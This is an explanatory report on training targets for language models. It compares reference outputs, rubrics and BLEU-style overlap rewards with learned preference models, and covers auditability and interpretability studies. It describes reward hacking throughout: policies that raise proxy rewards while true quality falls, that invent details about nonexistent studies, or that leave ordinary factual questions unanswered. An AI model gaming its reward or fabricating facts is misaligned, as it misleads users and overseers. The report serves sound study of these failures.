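# Reference Outputs and Rubrics as Training Targets, Compared with Learned Preference Models

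## What a training target is and what it means to audit one

A large language model first learns to predict text one token (a word or piece of a word) at a time. Developers then train it further to answer questions, follow instructions and refuse some requests. Much of this later training is reinforcement learning, in which the model writes answers, a procedure gives each answer a number called the reward, and an algorithm adjusts the model to make high-reward answers more likely. The model being trained is called the policy. The training target is everything that determines the reward: the material the developers have stored, the rule for scoring answers, and the prompts they apply it to.

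For chat assistants, the reward has usually come from a learned preference model (or reward model), a second neural network that developers fit to choices between pairs of answers. Its standards are encoded in its weights, the billions of numbers inside the network, where nobody can read them. In 2025 and 2026, researchers also tried targets that anyone can read: reference outputs, which are stored answers to compare new answers with, and rubrics, which are lists of written criteria. People who oversee training would rather have a target they can read, but how much it helps them depends on which part of it is readable and what they hope to do after reading it.

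### From a score to a changed model

The textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) introduces the method with the example of a thermostat. The thermostat switches a heater on or off, at first randomly, and earns a point whenever the room is within two degrees of the desired temperature. Over time it learns a sensible rule. For a language model, the action is a whole answer to a prompt, and the episode ends once that answer receives a single score. Unlike the thermostat, a language model starts out capable, so training can damage it as well as improve it.

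Group relative policy optimisation (GRPO), a widely used algorithm that researchers introduced in *DeepSeekMath* (2024), samples a group of answers to the same prompt and judges each against the others. If answer i has score rᵢ, its advantage is

Aᵢ = (rᵢ − mean of the group's scores) / (standard deviation of the group's scores)

If four answers score 0.8, 0.6, 0.4 and 0.2, their mean is 0.5. The squared distances from the mean are 0.09, 0.01, 0.01 and 0.09, which average 0.05. The standard deviation is the square root of that average, about 0.224. Dividing by the group size, as *expo* (2026) does in its statement of GRPO, is one convention for calculating it. The advantages are +1.34, +0.45, −0.45 and −1.34. The algorithm then makes the tokens of the first two answers more likely and those of the last two less likely, giving three times as much weight to the best and worst answers as to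 the middle ones.

This arithmetic matters to anyone who designs a target, because it keeps only how the answers score relative to one another. Scores of 0.08, 0.06, 0.04 and 0.02 give exactly the same advantages, so the best of four bad answers is still reinforced at full strength. Scores of 0.51, 0.50, 0.50 and 0.49 give +1.41, 0, 0 and −1.41. A tiny gap between two answers counts for as much as a large one, whether it reflects quality or some accident of the scoring rule. If most answers in a group receive the same score, the advantages shrink towards zero and the model learns almost nothing from the group, however many of the answers were wrong. *Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards for Small Search Agents* (2026) makes this point about coarse reward functions.

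Two brakes limit the change. One is a clip, which stops an update from gaining anything further once an answer's probability has moved a set distance from its value at sampling time. The other is a penalty for drifting from the starting model, known as the KL penalty after the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a measure of how far two probability distributions lie apart. In *DeepSeekMath* the penalty for a token is x − ln x − 1, where x is the starting model's probability for that token divided by the policy's. With no change x is 1 and the penalty is zero; if the policy has doubled the token's probability, x is 0.5 and the penalty is 0.19. A weight, β, then decides how much this counts. It was 0.04 in *DeepSeekMath* and only 0.001 in *DeepSeek-R1* (2025), the report on a well-known reasoning model from the Chinese company DeepSeek, whose developers also swapped in the latest policy as the point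 of comparison every 400 steps. *Klear-Reasoner* (2025) gives a GRPO objective with no drift term at all. So it would be unwise to count on this penalty to keep a policy in the region where its target is a good guide. (Papers call the comparison model the "reference model". It has nothing to do with reference outputs.)

### Fitting a preference model to pairs

To build a preference model, developers collect pairs of answers to the same prompt, with a record of which answer the judge preferred. They then assume that every answer has a hidden score r and that the chance of one answer beating another depends only on the difference between their scores. This is the Bradley–Terry model, an old statistical model of paired comparisons:

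P(i preferred to j) = 1 / (1 + e^−(rᵢ − rⱼ))

Suppose the network currently scores one answer 2.0 and the other 0.5. The difference is 1.5, so the formula predicts that the judge will prefer the first with probability 0.82. If the judge did, the loss (the quantity that fitting tries to make small) is −ln 0.82, or 0.20. If the judge chose the second, the loss is −ln 0.18, or 1.70, and fitting adjusts the weights strongly to narrow or reverse the gap. After fitting on tens of thousands of pairs, the network, a language model with one small added layer, can score any answer, including answers unlike any in the pairs. Adding 100 to every score would not change the predictions, so a score of 7.3 means nothing by itself.

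The judge can also be a model. For the helpfulness model in *DeepSeek-R1*, an earlier DeepSeek model compared each pair of answers four times in random order. The developers averaged the verdicts, discarded pairs with too small a difference, and balanced the lengths of chosen and rejected answers to reduce length bias, which left 66,000 pairs. An outsider with access could read every pair and check each of these choices but still not know the reward. *Open Problems and Fundamental Limitations of Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2023) points out that many different reward models can fit the same feedback, even with unlimited data.

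### Reference outputs and rubrics

Most of what people ask a chatbot has no answer key, but developers can do without a preference model when a question has one checkable answer. *DeepSeek-R1* compared final answers in mathematics with an answer key, ran code against tests, and added a reward for placing the reasoning between the right tags. This is called reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR).

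A reference output, the nearest substitute, is a good answer to the prompt written by a person or a model. The scoring rule measures how well a new answer compares with it. Supervised fine-tuning (SFT) trains the model to reproduce such an answer word by word, whereas reinforcement learning lets the model write its own answer and scores the result. In *From Verifiable Dot to Reward Chain*, Jiang, Wang and colleagues (2026) used GPT-4o-mini, a small OpenAI model, to pick out the key points in each reference and short keywords for each point, about 15% of the text in all. It also wrote small Python programs to check style properties such as length and formatting. The reward is the average of the keyword score and the style score.

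A rubric states what a good answer must do, without providing a sample answer. In an example from Jiang and colleagues, the reply to a harmful request should explain the risk, refuse, cite the relevant rule and offer something safer. A rubric reward based on these four requirements gives each one a weight and uses a language model, called an LLM judge, to mark each as met or not met.

### Stored material, scoring rule, prompts

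The three parts of a training target can differ in how readable they are, so calling the whole target "readable" or "opaque" hides too much. A preference model's pairs and prompts are plain text, but its scoring rule is a network. A reference output graded by an LLM judge is also plain text, and the scoring rule is again a network, though one that takes written instructions. In the method of Jiang and colleagues, everything that acts during training is text or code. However, a language model chose the keywords, and a reader can see which ones it chose but not why.

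Prompts are the easiest part to read, but they are perhaps also the easiest to overlook. If a reference set, meaning all the prompts and reference outputs in one training run, contains nothing about medication, then no reward bears directly on answers about medication. The policy's behaviour there depends on what carries over from other topics. Even a careful reader will miss this gap unless they also ask which entries are missing.

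A single run can also mix targets. In the second reinforcement learning stage of *DeepSeek-R1*, rules scored the mathematics, coding and logic prompts, while preference models scored the general ones. The stage included the general prompts only in the last 400 of its 1,700 steps.

### Reward hacking

The developers held the preference models back because, when they used the helpfulness model for longer, its reward rose while the policy's results on Codeforces, a competitive programming site, fell. This is reward hacking, which means raising the measured reward while moving away from the quality its designers wanted to measure. *Prompt Optimization Makes Reward Hacking Legible* (Biddulph and Carroll, 2026) uses a similar working definition, counting as hacking any behaviour that increases the proxy reward (the one in use) and decreases the true reward (the one people would be happy to optimise).

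*Defining and Characterizing Reward Hacking* (Skalse, Howe and colleagues, 2022) gave the first formal definition of reward hacking. Two reward functions are hackable if switching from some policy to another raises the first reward and lowers the second. In the paper's example, a robot can clean an attic, a bedroom and a kitchen. Its owner values each clean room at 1 but rewards only the attic. The robot therefore earns 1 for cleaning only the attic and 0 for cleaning the other two rooms, although the owner would prefer the two rooms. If the owner rewarded both the attic and the bedroom, no pair of the robot's choices would show this reversal.

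A small change in the true reward can make a proxy unsafe. Rewarding all three rooms equally is safe when their true values are 1, 1.5 and 2, with the kitchen worth 2. If the kitchen is worth 3 instead, the same proxy is unsafe, because the attic and bedroom together still score higher on the proxy but are now worth less than the kitchen. Skalse and colleagues also prove that if randomised policies are included, a proxy that ranks policies differently from the true reward can be unhackable only when one of the two rewards is constant, and therefore useless for training.

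The theorem shows that a harmful path exists, but not that training will take it, and the authors call their definition conservative. Still, the robot's proxy is hackable even though it consists of three numbers that anyone can read, and the proof does not depend on whether a proxy is legible.

### Four tests of an auditable target

*Can AI be Auditable?* (2025) defines auditability as what allows interested third parties to probe, understand and review how a system behaves. This describes the aim fairly but is too loose to apply to a scoring rule. Lipton (2016), in *The Mythos of Model Interpretability*, offers sharper notions, originally for predictive models. "Simulatability" means that a person can step through the whole calculation in reasonable time, and "decomposability" means that each part of it has a plain meaning. Lipton also discusses contestability, the demand that people be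 able to challenge the stated reasons for a decision and have the decision changed if the reasons prove false. Applied to training targets, these ideas become four questions.

1. Can a person read it? The stored material, the rule and the prompts should be in a form that a human being can take in, and in a quantity that somebody will actually get through.
2. Can a person predict the score of a new answer before running the rule?
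3. Can a person trace a given score to its cause, such as a missing keyword or an unmet criterion? It helps to have logs. *What Broke & Why* (2026), a practitioner's guide, recommends storing every sampled answer with the separate components of its reward, since the total alone does not show how the policy earned it.
4. Can a person correct it, changing the faulty part without disturbing the rest in unknown ways?

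Description and prediction need separate checks. *Auditability Is Not One Property* (Liu, 2026) extracted readable if-then rules from eight small networks that had each learned to balance a pole on a cart. The networks' rule sets overlapped a good deal (0.56 on a scale where 1 means identical), yet in new situations the networks chose the same action only 51.4% of the time, about what chance would give with two actions. The experiment used policies trained on toy control tasks, so its results do not transfer directly to language model targets, but it does show that passing a test of description does not guarantee passing a test of prediction.

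### From exact match to preference model

Some scoring rules are easier for a person to follow than others. Suppose the prompt is "Why is the sky blue?" and the reference output is "Air molecules scatter short blue wavelengths more than long red ones." A new answer, "Blue light bounces off the air far more than red light does", is right, while another, "Air molecules scatter long red wavelengths more than short blue ones", is wrong.

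Exact match rejects both answers. A rule that counts shared words gives the correct answer 5 out of 12 and the false one 11 out of 11. (BLEU, a machine translation measure that some researchers use as a reward, also counts shared runs of words and would deduct something for the changed order.) An auditor can predict this result by hand, trace its exact cause and repair the rule. Word counting therefore does well on all four tests, even though it scores the false answer above the correct one here.

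An LLM judge would very probably grade both answers correctly. The auditor can read its instructions and the reference, but cannot work out its score by hand. Any explanation the judge gives is more output from the same network and may not describe what caused the score. A preference model returns only a number, and fixing the model requires collecting new pairs and retraining.

| Scoring rule | Predict a new score? | Trace a score? | Correct it? |
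|---|---|---|---|
| Exact match with an answer key | Yes | Yes | Edit the key |
| Keyword and code checks | Yes, with some patience | To a keyword or a line of code | Edit the keyword or the code |
| Word overlap with a reference | Roughly, or exactly by calculation | To the shared words | Edit or add references |
| LLM judge with a reference or rubric | Often, without certainty | To a criterion, but not to the reason for the verdict | Rewrite the text and test again |
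| Learned preference model | Only by experience with it | Hardly | New pairs and retraining |

Some rules don't fit the scale well. RLPR, for example, uses the probability that the policy itself assigns to the reference answer as the score, so the stored text is readable but the policy computes the score during training.

Ordering the rules by legibility also doesn't show which one trains the better model. Jiang and colleagues used GRPO to train the same 3-billion-parameter model under several rules and averaged each version's scores over five open-ended benchmarks. Keyword and code checks reached 31.1, a preference model 28.8, a rubric judge 28.3, RLPR 27.5 and BLEU 23.8. The keyword and code checks were their own method, and this is one comparison on small models, but it shows no simple tradeoff between legibility and performance.

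### The case for readable targets, and the doubts

The argument for readable targets is that people can find faults and edit them out before training, whereas a bad tendency in a preference model may come to light only after a policy has exploited it. The *DeepSeek-R1* team avoided using neural reward models on reasoning tasks for similar reasons, citing their susceptibility to hacking in large-scale training and the resources needed to retrain them. There is also some indirect evidence that text helps overseers. In three environments with deliberately flawed rewards, Biddulph and Carroll had an optimiser improve a model by rewriting its instructions without changing its weights. Among models that hacked often, a monitor that read these instructions recognised the hack more reliably than one that read the reasoning of models trained by reinforcement learning. Deleting the offending passages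 also reduced the hacking. The comparison favoured the instructions because a model can carry out the chosen hacks without written reasoning, and the readable text was the learned strategy rather than the training target, which was left unchanged. Still, advocates of readable targets hope to correct them in the same way, by finding and deleting faulty text.

Readable training targets can still be hard to audit because of their size. Lipton argues that an unwieldy list of rules can be less transparent than a compact neural network, and a reference set may contain tens of thousands of answers. A readable score also remains a proxy. American credit scores come from a simple statistical model that its makers chose partly for interpretability, yet borrowers raise their scores by requesting higher credit limits, which does nothing for their ability to repay. A policy does not need to read the formula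 to find such loopholes, because sampling and scoring will lead it to them. In *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models*, Wang, Tian and colleagues (2026) describe learned, AI-judged and verifiable rewards alike as lossy compressions of what people want, and they list rubric grading among the settings where policies exploit the evaluator. Rules also tend to be narrow. In *Sailing by the Stars*, a survey of reward methods, Wu (2025) credits trained reward models with a flexibility across tasks that rule-based rewards usually lack. The *DeepSeek-R1* developers, despite their wariness, went back to preference models to score helpfulness in ordinary conversation.

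## What a learned preference model hides and what auditors can recover

The last step inside a preference model is simple arithmetic. The network turns the prompt and the answer into a list of numbers, h, multiplies each number by a fixed weight, and adds up the products and a constant:

r = w · h + b

In Skywork-Reward-Llama-3.1-8B, an openly published reward model, h has 4,096 entries, and anyone who downloads the model can print the 4,096 weights in w. Suppose the 812th weight is 0.03. This shows that the reward rises when the 812th entry of h rises, but not what kind of answer raises that entry. The network computes the entry from the whole text, through 32 layers and about eight billion weights, and nothing in the file links it to politeness or truth. Auditors have therefore tried scoring huge numbers of answers to look for patterns, altering the computation, and examining the comparisons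 used to train the model.

### Scoring every one-word answer

A language model has a fixed vocabulary of tokens, so auditors can score every possible one-token answer to a prompt. In *Reward Model Interpretability via Optimal and Pessimal Tokens*, Christian, Kirk and colleagues (2025) did this for ten open reward models, using the question "What, in one word, is the greatest thing ever?" Nine of the models were from the top twenty of RewardBench, a public leaderboard. This method, called exhaustive token search, scores about 128,000 tokens for models built on Meta's Llama 3 and about 256,000 for those built on Google's Gemma 2.

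Two models from the same developer produced very different lists. The Gemma-based one had variants of "love" at the top and slurs and words for violence at the bottom. The Llama-based one had "freedom" at the top and mostly fragments of computer code at the bottom, but "homosexuals" had the second-lowest score. The researchers suspect that the model scores words for minority groups low because they appear mainly in the rejected answers of the preference data. A developer would be unlikely to write such a criterion into a rubric, and a good leaderboard rank does not reveal it.

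Common English words also tended to score higher than rare ones. This pattern seems to come from the base model, the language model that developers train into a preference model, rather than from anyone's preferences.

### Freedom and love

Christian, Thompson and colleagues (2026) tested this suspicion in *Reward Models Inherit Value Biases from Pretraining*. They ran exhaustive token search on the same ten models with 54 prompts. Half the prompts asked for the greatest thing ever, or something similar, and half asked for the worst. To measure values from the rankings, they used word lists that psychologists had compiled and validated. One list covers agency, the pursuit of individual goals ("success", "skills"), and communion, the forming of relationships ("friends", "love").

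On the positive prompts, Llama-based models ranked agency words higher than Gemma-based models did, and Gemma-based models ranked communion words higher. The pattern reversed on the negative prompts, as expected if the scores reflect something like values. The differences were medium-sized, at 0.40 to 0.43 standard deviations. Describing them as "freedom against love" slightly overstates them, because communion words outnumbered agency words among the ten top-scoring words in both groups. The Gemma-based models averaged five communion words and no agency words, while the Llama-based models averaged 3.67 and 2.33. Results on a second word list, for five moral foundations, were less consistent. Gemma-based models ranked words about loyalty and sanctity higher whether the prompt asked for the best thing or the worst, which looks more like a general boost for certain words than a value.

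The split appeared in the base models too. Christian and colleagues compared the probabilities that Gemma 2 2B and Llama 3.2 3B assign to 82 agency and communion nouns, and found the same pattern even in the versions that had only learned to predict text. They then compared the two models without choosing any words in advance, using a result from the mathematics of reinforcement learning. When training maximises a reward r under a drift penalty, the ideal final model is

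π_final(y) ∝ π_start(y) · exp(β · r(y))

where π(y) is a model's probability for answer y and β sets the strength of the reward. This can be run backwards. Take any two models, pretend that training turned the first into the second, and the reward that would have done so is, up to scale and a constant, the logarithm of the ratio of their probabilities.

Very improbable tokens dominate raw log ratios. A token whose probability rises from one in a billion to one in a million has a log ratio of 6.9, while a sensible word that rises from 0.1 to 0.4 has a log ratio of only 1.4. So the researchers multiplied each log ratio by the average of the two probabilities, which gives the sensible word a score of 0.35 and the improbable token a score of almost zero. With Gemma as the first model and Llama as the second, "Freedom" scored highest of about 85,000 shared tokens, and "Love" scored lowest apart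 from a formatting mark. "Freedom" outscored "Love" in all 21 pairings of Llama and Gemma models of different sizes, and the gap generally grew with size.

More preference data reduced the difference between bases but did not always remove it. The team fitted its own preference models on the two bases with identical data and settings. With about 77,000 pairs, the gap was widest at the start, narrowed, and settled about a third of the way through training without closing. In runs with 13,000 to 106,000 pairs from another collection, more data helped, but its source mattered little. It took roughly 100,000 pairs to mitigate the difference between Llama and Gemma. The helpfulness model behind *DeepSeek-R1* was trained on 66,000 pairs, but it used a different base, so the 100,000 figure may not apply to it. Models built on Alibaba's Qwen still differed from both after 100,000 pairs. Two published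 models, one built on Llama and one on Gemma, were fitted to more than 630,000 comparisons and also showed a striking gap, possibly because their developers used a method that preserves more of the base model.

An auditor could read all 77,000 pairs, confirm that both models were trained on them, and still be unable to explain why their scores differ. The base model therefore also helps determine the reward, and its training text is far too large to read. One limit of this evidence is that it concerns short answers to odd questions, although the 2025 study found similar patterns in longer answers built by automated search. Another is that the experiments stop at the reward model, so the effect on a trained policy is an inference from the top-scoring words.

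### Tracing a score through the network

Token search shows what a model scores highly but not how it computes the score. *reward-lens* (Nadaf, 2026) presents a software library for examining that computation. Each layer of the network has two components, and each component adds its output to a running total that ends up as h. Because the final step is a weighted sum, the reward splits exactly into one contribution per component (64 in a 32-layer model), plus a starting term and the constant. This method is called linear attribution.

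Nadaf used activation patching to test whether the components credited with the largest contributions to the reward matter most. The program takes a preferred and a rejected answer to the same prompt, replaces one component's output for the preferred answer with its output for the rejected one, reruns the rest of the network and records the change in reward. For one pair about helpfulness in the Skywork model, the component credited with the largest contribution, 5.60 points, was in the last layer, but patching it barely changed the reward. Patching a first-layer component credited with an unremarkable contribution moved the reward by 30.31 points.

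Across all 64 components, the rank correlation between attribution and patching effect (1 would mean the same order, 0 no relation) averaged −0.256 for Skywork and −0.027 for ArmoRM, a reward model that combines 19 separate objectives. Nadaf explains the mismatch by redundancy: other routes compensate when a late component is disturbed, while everything downstream depends on the early ones. For the same reason, a big effect in the first layer is weak evidence of why one answer scored higher than another. The test used only one pair for each of three qualities in each model, so the correlations are rough, but they give no support for treating attribution as an explanation.

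The library's other tools also require caution. One adds a "concept direction" to the network's internal state and measures how the reward changes. In Skywork, adding confidence raised the reward, but so did adding hedging, its near opposite, so it is unclear what the directions had captured. Adding agreement raised the reward most, yet two test pairs for sycophancy (telling users what they want to hear) suggested that the model penalises sycophancy heavily. Results like these are leads for further testing. Outsiders cannot use this method on the large laboratories' closed reward models because it requires access to the weights.

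### Reading the comparisons instead

A preference dataset holds too many comparisons for anyone to read. *What's In My Human Feedback?* (Movva, Milli and colleagues, 2026) introduces a method for summarising them. It converts each answer into an embedding, a list of numbers that represents its content, and subtracts one answer's list from the other's. A small network called a sparse autoencoder then learns to rebuild these differences from 32 features, of which about four are active for any pair. A language model is given pairs with high values on a feature and describes how the two answers differ. A regression then estimates how much each feature changes an answer's chance of being chosen, with length held constant.

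The researchers applied this to seven widely used datasets and found that some contradict each other. On LMArena, a site where visitors vote between two chatbots' answers, refusing a request lowered an answer's predicted chance of winning by 31 percentage points, and the favoured answer often had toxic content. In HH-RLHF, an older dataset from the AI company Anthropic, going along with a violent or illegal request lowered the predicted chance by 14 points. Developers commonly mix such datasets, so a preference model fitted to the mixture is trained on conflicting preferences about harmful requests. An earlier tool, *Inverse Constitutional AI* (2024), prompts a language model to compress preference data into written principles. In a comparison by Movva and colleagues, it found fewer significant preferences and missed the one against refusals.

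Auditors still need to check descriptions of this kind against the text. In one dataset, answers that stressed environmental sustainability lost 34 points, although three quarters of the annotators placed themselves in the political centre or on the left. Reading the pairs suggested that these answers lost because sustainability was irrelevant to the prompts. A preference model could still learn to penalize answers that stress sustainability when it is relevant.

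In *Anatomy of Post-Training*, Bhalla, Loeffler and colleagues (2026) tested whether descriptions of preference data could predict the effects of training on it. The descriptions did better than Liu's readable rules, which had failed a test of prediction. The researchers compared chosen and rejected answers in Dolci, an open preference dataset, to predict which features would become more common, and then trained an 8-billion-parameter Llama model on the data. For patterns across the whole dataset, the predictions explained 90% of the variation in what changed (R² = 0.9). For patterns tied to one kind of prompt, some present in only about 0.1% of the data, they explained 58%.

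Before training, the auditors found examples in the preference data that rewarded compliance with unsafe requests, and others that rewarded flattering replies to people with speculative physics theories. The trained model did refuse fewer unsafe requests. However, it was trained with direct preference optimisation (DPO), which fits the policy to the preference pairs without a separate reward model, so training did not involve a search for high-scoring answers that no annotator had seen.

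### What a policy finds in the reward

Reinforcement learning does conduct that search. In *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (2022), Gao, Schulman and Hilton showed that a policy's score on a learned reward model parts company with its true quality in a predictable way as optimisation continues. Wang, Du and colleagues (2026), in *Rent-Seeking Language Models*, measured how much of the gain is real and what makes up the rest. They trained small policies against small preference models and let the average of two larger reward models, the "gold" reward, stand for true quality. Their capture index is

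1 − (gain in gold reward / gain in the preference model's reward)

with both rewards in standard deviations. If the preference model's reward rises by 2 and the gold reward by 1, the index is 0.5, and half the gain is empty. After 600 steps it stood between 0.41 and 0.66. The gold reward levelled off without collapsing, which the researchers credit to the drift penalty.

The policies behaved differently depending on which preference model they were trained against. One preference model was built on Qwen and the other on Llama. Both learned from the same pool of comparisons, and the team had matched them at 79.8% accuracy on held-out pairs. The team then asked the trained policies about studies, laws and towns that do not exist. Policies trained against the Qwen-based model made up details in 97% to 100% of cases. Those trained against the Llama-based model did so in only 17% and 30% of cases,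 but they left 67% and 98% of ordinary factual questions unanswered, typically explaining how to look the answer up. Neither preference model could check facts. The Qwen-based model rewarded confident specifics and the Llama-based model rewarded the appearance of diligence, a difference that could not be seen from their equal accuracy scores.

Wang and colleagues also tried to itemise the empty gains by deleting suspicious features, such as formatting, disclaimers and closing summaries, and rescoring the answers. Eight deletion rules and a separate estimate for length together explained at most half of the gains. Checking answers during training worked better. When the gold reward replaced the preference model's score on a random 20% of answers, with small penalties for empty reward, an independent judge preferred the final policy's answers to the starting model's 71.4% of the time. The figure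 was 67.2% with checks on 2% of answers and penalties ten times as large, and 66.6% with no checks. A length penalty did worse than no checks. The policies and preference models had only one to two billion parameters, and the gold reward is itself learned, so errors that all these models share would not show up.

### The case for preference models

Defenders of learned preference models can fairly reply that auditors can read the comparison data as readily as any reference set. The findings on LMArena and Dolci came from the data alone, before anyone trained a policy.

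Preference models can also score answers to prompts that have no stored answer. Wang and colleagues fitted them on 20,000 prompts, then used them to score policies on 10,000 different ones, for which nobody needed to supply a good answer. Between a third and three fifths of the resulting gain was real by the gold standard. More data also improves preference models. When the researchers picked the best of 64 sampled answers, the capture index fell from 0.42 for models fitted to 5,000 pairs to 0.17 for those fitted to 80,000.

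The deepest argument for preference models is that people can make judgements they cannot explain. *Human-in-the-Loop Interpretability Prior* (2018) points to many studies of preferences that researchers have to learn from people directly, because they are hard to state as something a computer can calculate. Chatbot data show some sign of this. The 32 named features of Movva and colleagues captured on average 67% of a reward model's improvement over guessing. The remaining third may include a sense of tact or timing that no rubric would catch. It may equally include annotators' quirks, or something like the low score for "homosexuals", and nobody has a way to separate these. Part of what a preference model contains beyond anyone's written criteria also comes from its base model, not the annotators. Unspoken judgement is therefore a good reason to collect comparisons, but a weaker reason to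 trust what a network learns from them.

### The four tests

A person can read the preference pairs, and a list of 32 features is short enough to read in full, but a person can't read the preference model's scoring rule.

A person can only loosely predict a preference model's scores. On the usual scale, where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect, the named features reached 0.672 and a fitted reward model reached 0.766, excluding questions with objectively right answers. Auditors are better at forecasting broad shifts in a policy's behaviour than at predicting which of two answers will be preferred.

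Tracing a score to its cause is the weakest point. Attribution is quick but did not identify the components that mattered. A full round of patching takes about half an hour for one pair on a high-end chip, and it identifies only a layer, which falls short of explaining the score.

Two studies suggest that people can partly correct a learned preference model even though its weights are opaque. Movva and colleagues took the 1,000 LMArena pairs where the feature for refusing harmful requests was strongest, swapped the chosen and rejected answers, and trained a new reward model. Accuracy on a safety benchmark rose from 8.9% to 46.2%, compared with 25% for guessing, with no loss elsewhere. Bhalla and colleagues subtracted a score for an unwanted concept from the reward during training, which fairly consistently restored refusals of harmful requests in models of 7 to 70 billion parameters.

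Their other corrections were less successful. Their attempts to reduce one kind of formatting, such as bold type, often reduced other kinds too. Of four behaviours tied to particular prompts, including the flattery about physics, only the invention of web links fell by a statistically reliable amount. Removing examples of questionable fan fiction from the preference data did not stop the trained model from producing more of it, probably because an earlier training set contained many more examples.

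*From Weights to Words* (Wojtowicz, Nayak and Andreas, 2026) presents a method that lets people correct what it infers about their preferences. It asks a language model for reasons to choose each of two options, condenses the reasons into about ten named dimensions, such as "privacy" or "emotional depth", and fits a person's preferences using only those dimensions. In experiments with 450 people judging moral dilemmas and 449 choosing films, the named dimensions predicted held-out choices better than the same number of random dimensions, by 8.1 percentage points for the dilemmas and 6.8 for the films. Chatbot answers were harder to describe this way, with fifteen named dimensions covering only 6% of the variation among them, and the team did not test those dimensions with people.

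Some participants could also confirm or reject what the model had inferred from each choice. This raised accuracy by another 4.5 points for moral dilemmas but had no measurable effect for films, even though participants clearly preferred the summaries that included their edits. Overseers may likewise approve an inaccurate plain-language account of a preference model, and testing the account on new comparisons would show whether they have.

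## Scoring an answer by its overlap with a reference

A program can reward an answer for the words it shares with a reference output. The calculation needs no neural network, and anyone who has both texts can repeat it. The best-known measure of this kind is BLEU, a translation metric from 2002. Early attempts to train models on BLEU and similar metrics had poor enough results to discourage most people. In *BLEUBERI*, Chang, Kim and colleagues (2025) revived the idea for chat models and found BLEU nearly as good a reward as a preference model, but Jiang and colleagues, whose keyword method appeared in January 2026, found it much worse.

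### How BLEU works

BLEU looks for short sequences of words that occur in both texts, from single words up to runs of four. For each length n, the precision pₙ is the share of the answer's sequences that also occur in the reference. A sequence earns credit only as often as it occurs in the reference, so an answer gains nothing by repeating a matching word. BLEU then combines the precisions:

BLEU = BP · exp(Σ wₙ ln pₙ)

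The weights wₙ are normally equal and add up to 1, which makes the second factor the geometric mean of the precisions. The first factor, BP, is a brevity penalty. If the answer has c words and the reference has r, BP is 1 when c is greater than r, and e^(1 − r/c) otherwise.

Suppose the reference is "The treaty was signed in Paris in 1951". This simplified example counts only one- and two-word sequences and ignores capitals, so the score is BP · √(p₁p₂). An answer that copies the sentence but changes the year to 1952 matches seven of its eight words and six of its seven pairs, and scores √(7/8 × 6/7) = 0.87. A correct paraphrase, "Delegates concluded the agreement in 1951 in Paris", matches five of eight words and two of seven pairs ("in 1951" and "in Paris"), and scores √(5/8 × 2/7) = 0.42. If GRPO sampled only these two answers, the false one would get an advantage of +1 and the true one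 −1.

The full version, which counts sequences of up to four words, scores the false answer 0.84 and the paraphrase zero, because the paraphrase shares no three-word sequence with the reference. In practice, programs smooth the counts slightly to avoid such zeros.

The brevity penalty (BP) keeps very short answers from scoring high on precision alone. The two-word answer "in 1951" has perfect precision because everything in it occurs in the reference. But with c = 2 and r = 8, BP is e^−3, which lowers the score to about 0.05.

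A second reference can raise the paraphrase's score, because BLEU counts a sequence as a match if it occurs in any reference. If the developers add "Delegates concluded the agreement in Paris in 1951", the paraphrase rises to 0.93 and the false answer stays at 0.87. The paraphrase now correctly ranks higher, but the wrong year still lowers the false answer's score by only 0.13, because BLEU treats the year as one word among eight.

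### Why researchers gave up on overlap rewards

*Google's Neural Machine Translation System* (2016) describes a system that Google's developers first trained to reproduce human translations and then refined by reinforcement learning, with BLEU as the reward. From English to French, refinement raised the score of a combination of eight models from 40.35 to 41.16 on BLEU's 100-point scale. Human raters scored translations of 500 sentences from 0 to 6 and gave the unrefined version 4.46 and the refined one 4.44. The developers offered several possible reasons for the lack of improvement in the ratings, including the small sample and the small gain in BLEU, but they doubted the method enough to leave it out of their experiments on Google's own, much larger data.

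In summarisation, training on overlap made the output less readable. *A Deep Reinforced Model for Abstractive Summarization* (2017) used ROUGE-L, a relative of BLEU that finds the longest sequence of words occurring in both texts in the same order, with gaps allowed. Training on this reward raised the ROUGE-L score on news summaries from 35.5 to 39.1. But when five people rated each of 100 summaries from 1 to 10, average readability fell from 6.76 to 4.18. One summary of a Formula 1 report trailed off into "Lewis Hamilton has. In 11 races. . The race. To lead 2,000 laps." It scored 50.0 on single-word overlap, against 41.6 for the summary by the model trained only to imitate references.

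The same researchers also trained a model on a blend of ROUGE-L and ordinary imitation. Its ROUGE-L score was lower (36.9), but its readability score was the best of the three (7.04). An overlap reward could therefore help as long as something else kept the sentences grammatical. *Answers Unite! Unsupervised Metrics for Reinforced Summarization Models* (2019) similarly argues that a system that optimises ROUGE may lose what it had learned about language, and that using ROUGE for both reward and evaluation probably amplifies the metric's faults.

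Researchers then turned to learned measures. *Reward Optimization for Neural Machine Translation with Learned Metrics* (2021) describes training with BLEURT, a neural network fitted to human ratings of translations. In Japanese-to-English translation, this training lowered the BLEU score from 28.8 to 20.8. Human raters still found that the BLEURT-trained model's translations left out less of the meaning, but their ratings of adequacy were uneven.

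### BLEU against human choices

Chang and colleagues had two reasons to try again. Language models had become much better writers, so training one on a crude reward was less likely to ruin its output, and strong models could supply good references cheaply. They first tested how often BLEU picks the answer that people prefer. They took 900 comparisons from Chatbot Arena (now LMArena) and had nine language models write a reference for every prompt. Some models refused some prompts, which left 889 comparisons.

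Always choosing the longer answer agreed with the human voters 65.1% of the time, and BLEU with five references by different models agreed 74.2% of the time. The paper's results section lists a Skywork reward model with 8 billion parameters at 76.7% and one with 27 billion at 77.6%. Its introduction lists the larger model at 75.6%, which would put BLEU 1.4 points behind it instead of 3.4. The appendix can't be used to check either figure, because its breakdown by task type uses a different and larger sample. 77.6% seems more likely, because 75.6% would place the larger model below the smaller one, which ranks lower on RewardBench. With 889 comparisons, each percentage has a sampling error of about 1.5 points, so BLEU is close to the reward models on either figure.

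The choice of reference made more difference than that. A single reference by Claude 3.7 Sonnet or GPT-4o gave over 72% agreement, while one by a very small Qwen model gave 60.9%, which is worse than choosing by length. Gemini 2.5 Pro, a stronger model, gave only 69.5%, probably because its references were 4.5 times as long as the answers being graded. When a reference is that long, unmatched sequences outweigh the informative ones.

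Word matches with the reference are sometimes informative. One prompt asked for the world population in 2000, in Ukrainian and in English. The reference had a heading for each language and the figure 6.1 billion. An answer with both headings and the right figure scored 0.18, while one with 5.1 billion in its English part scored 0.10. Both scores are low, but GRPO uses only the difference between them. BLEU came closest to the reward models on writing and code and did poorly on mathematics, where two correct answers can look quite different.

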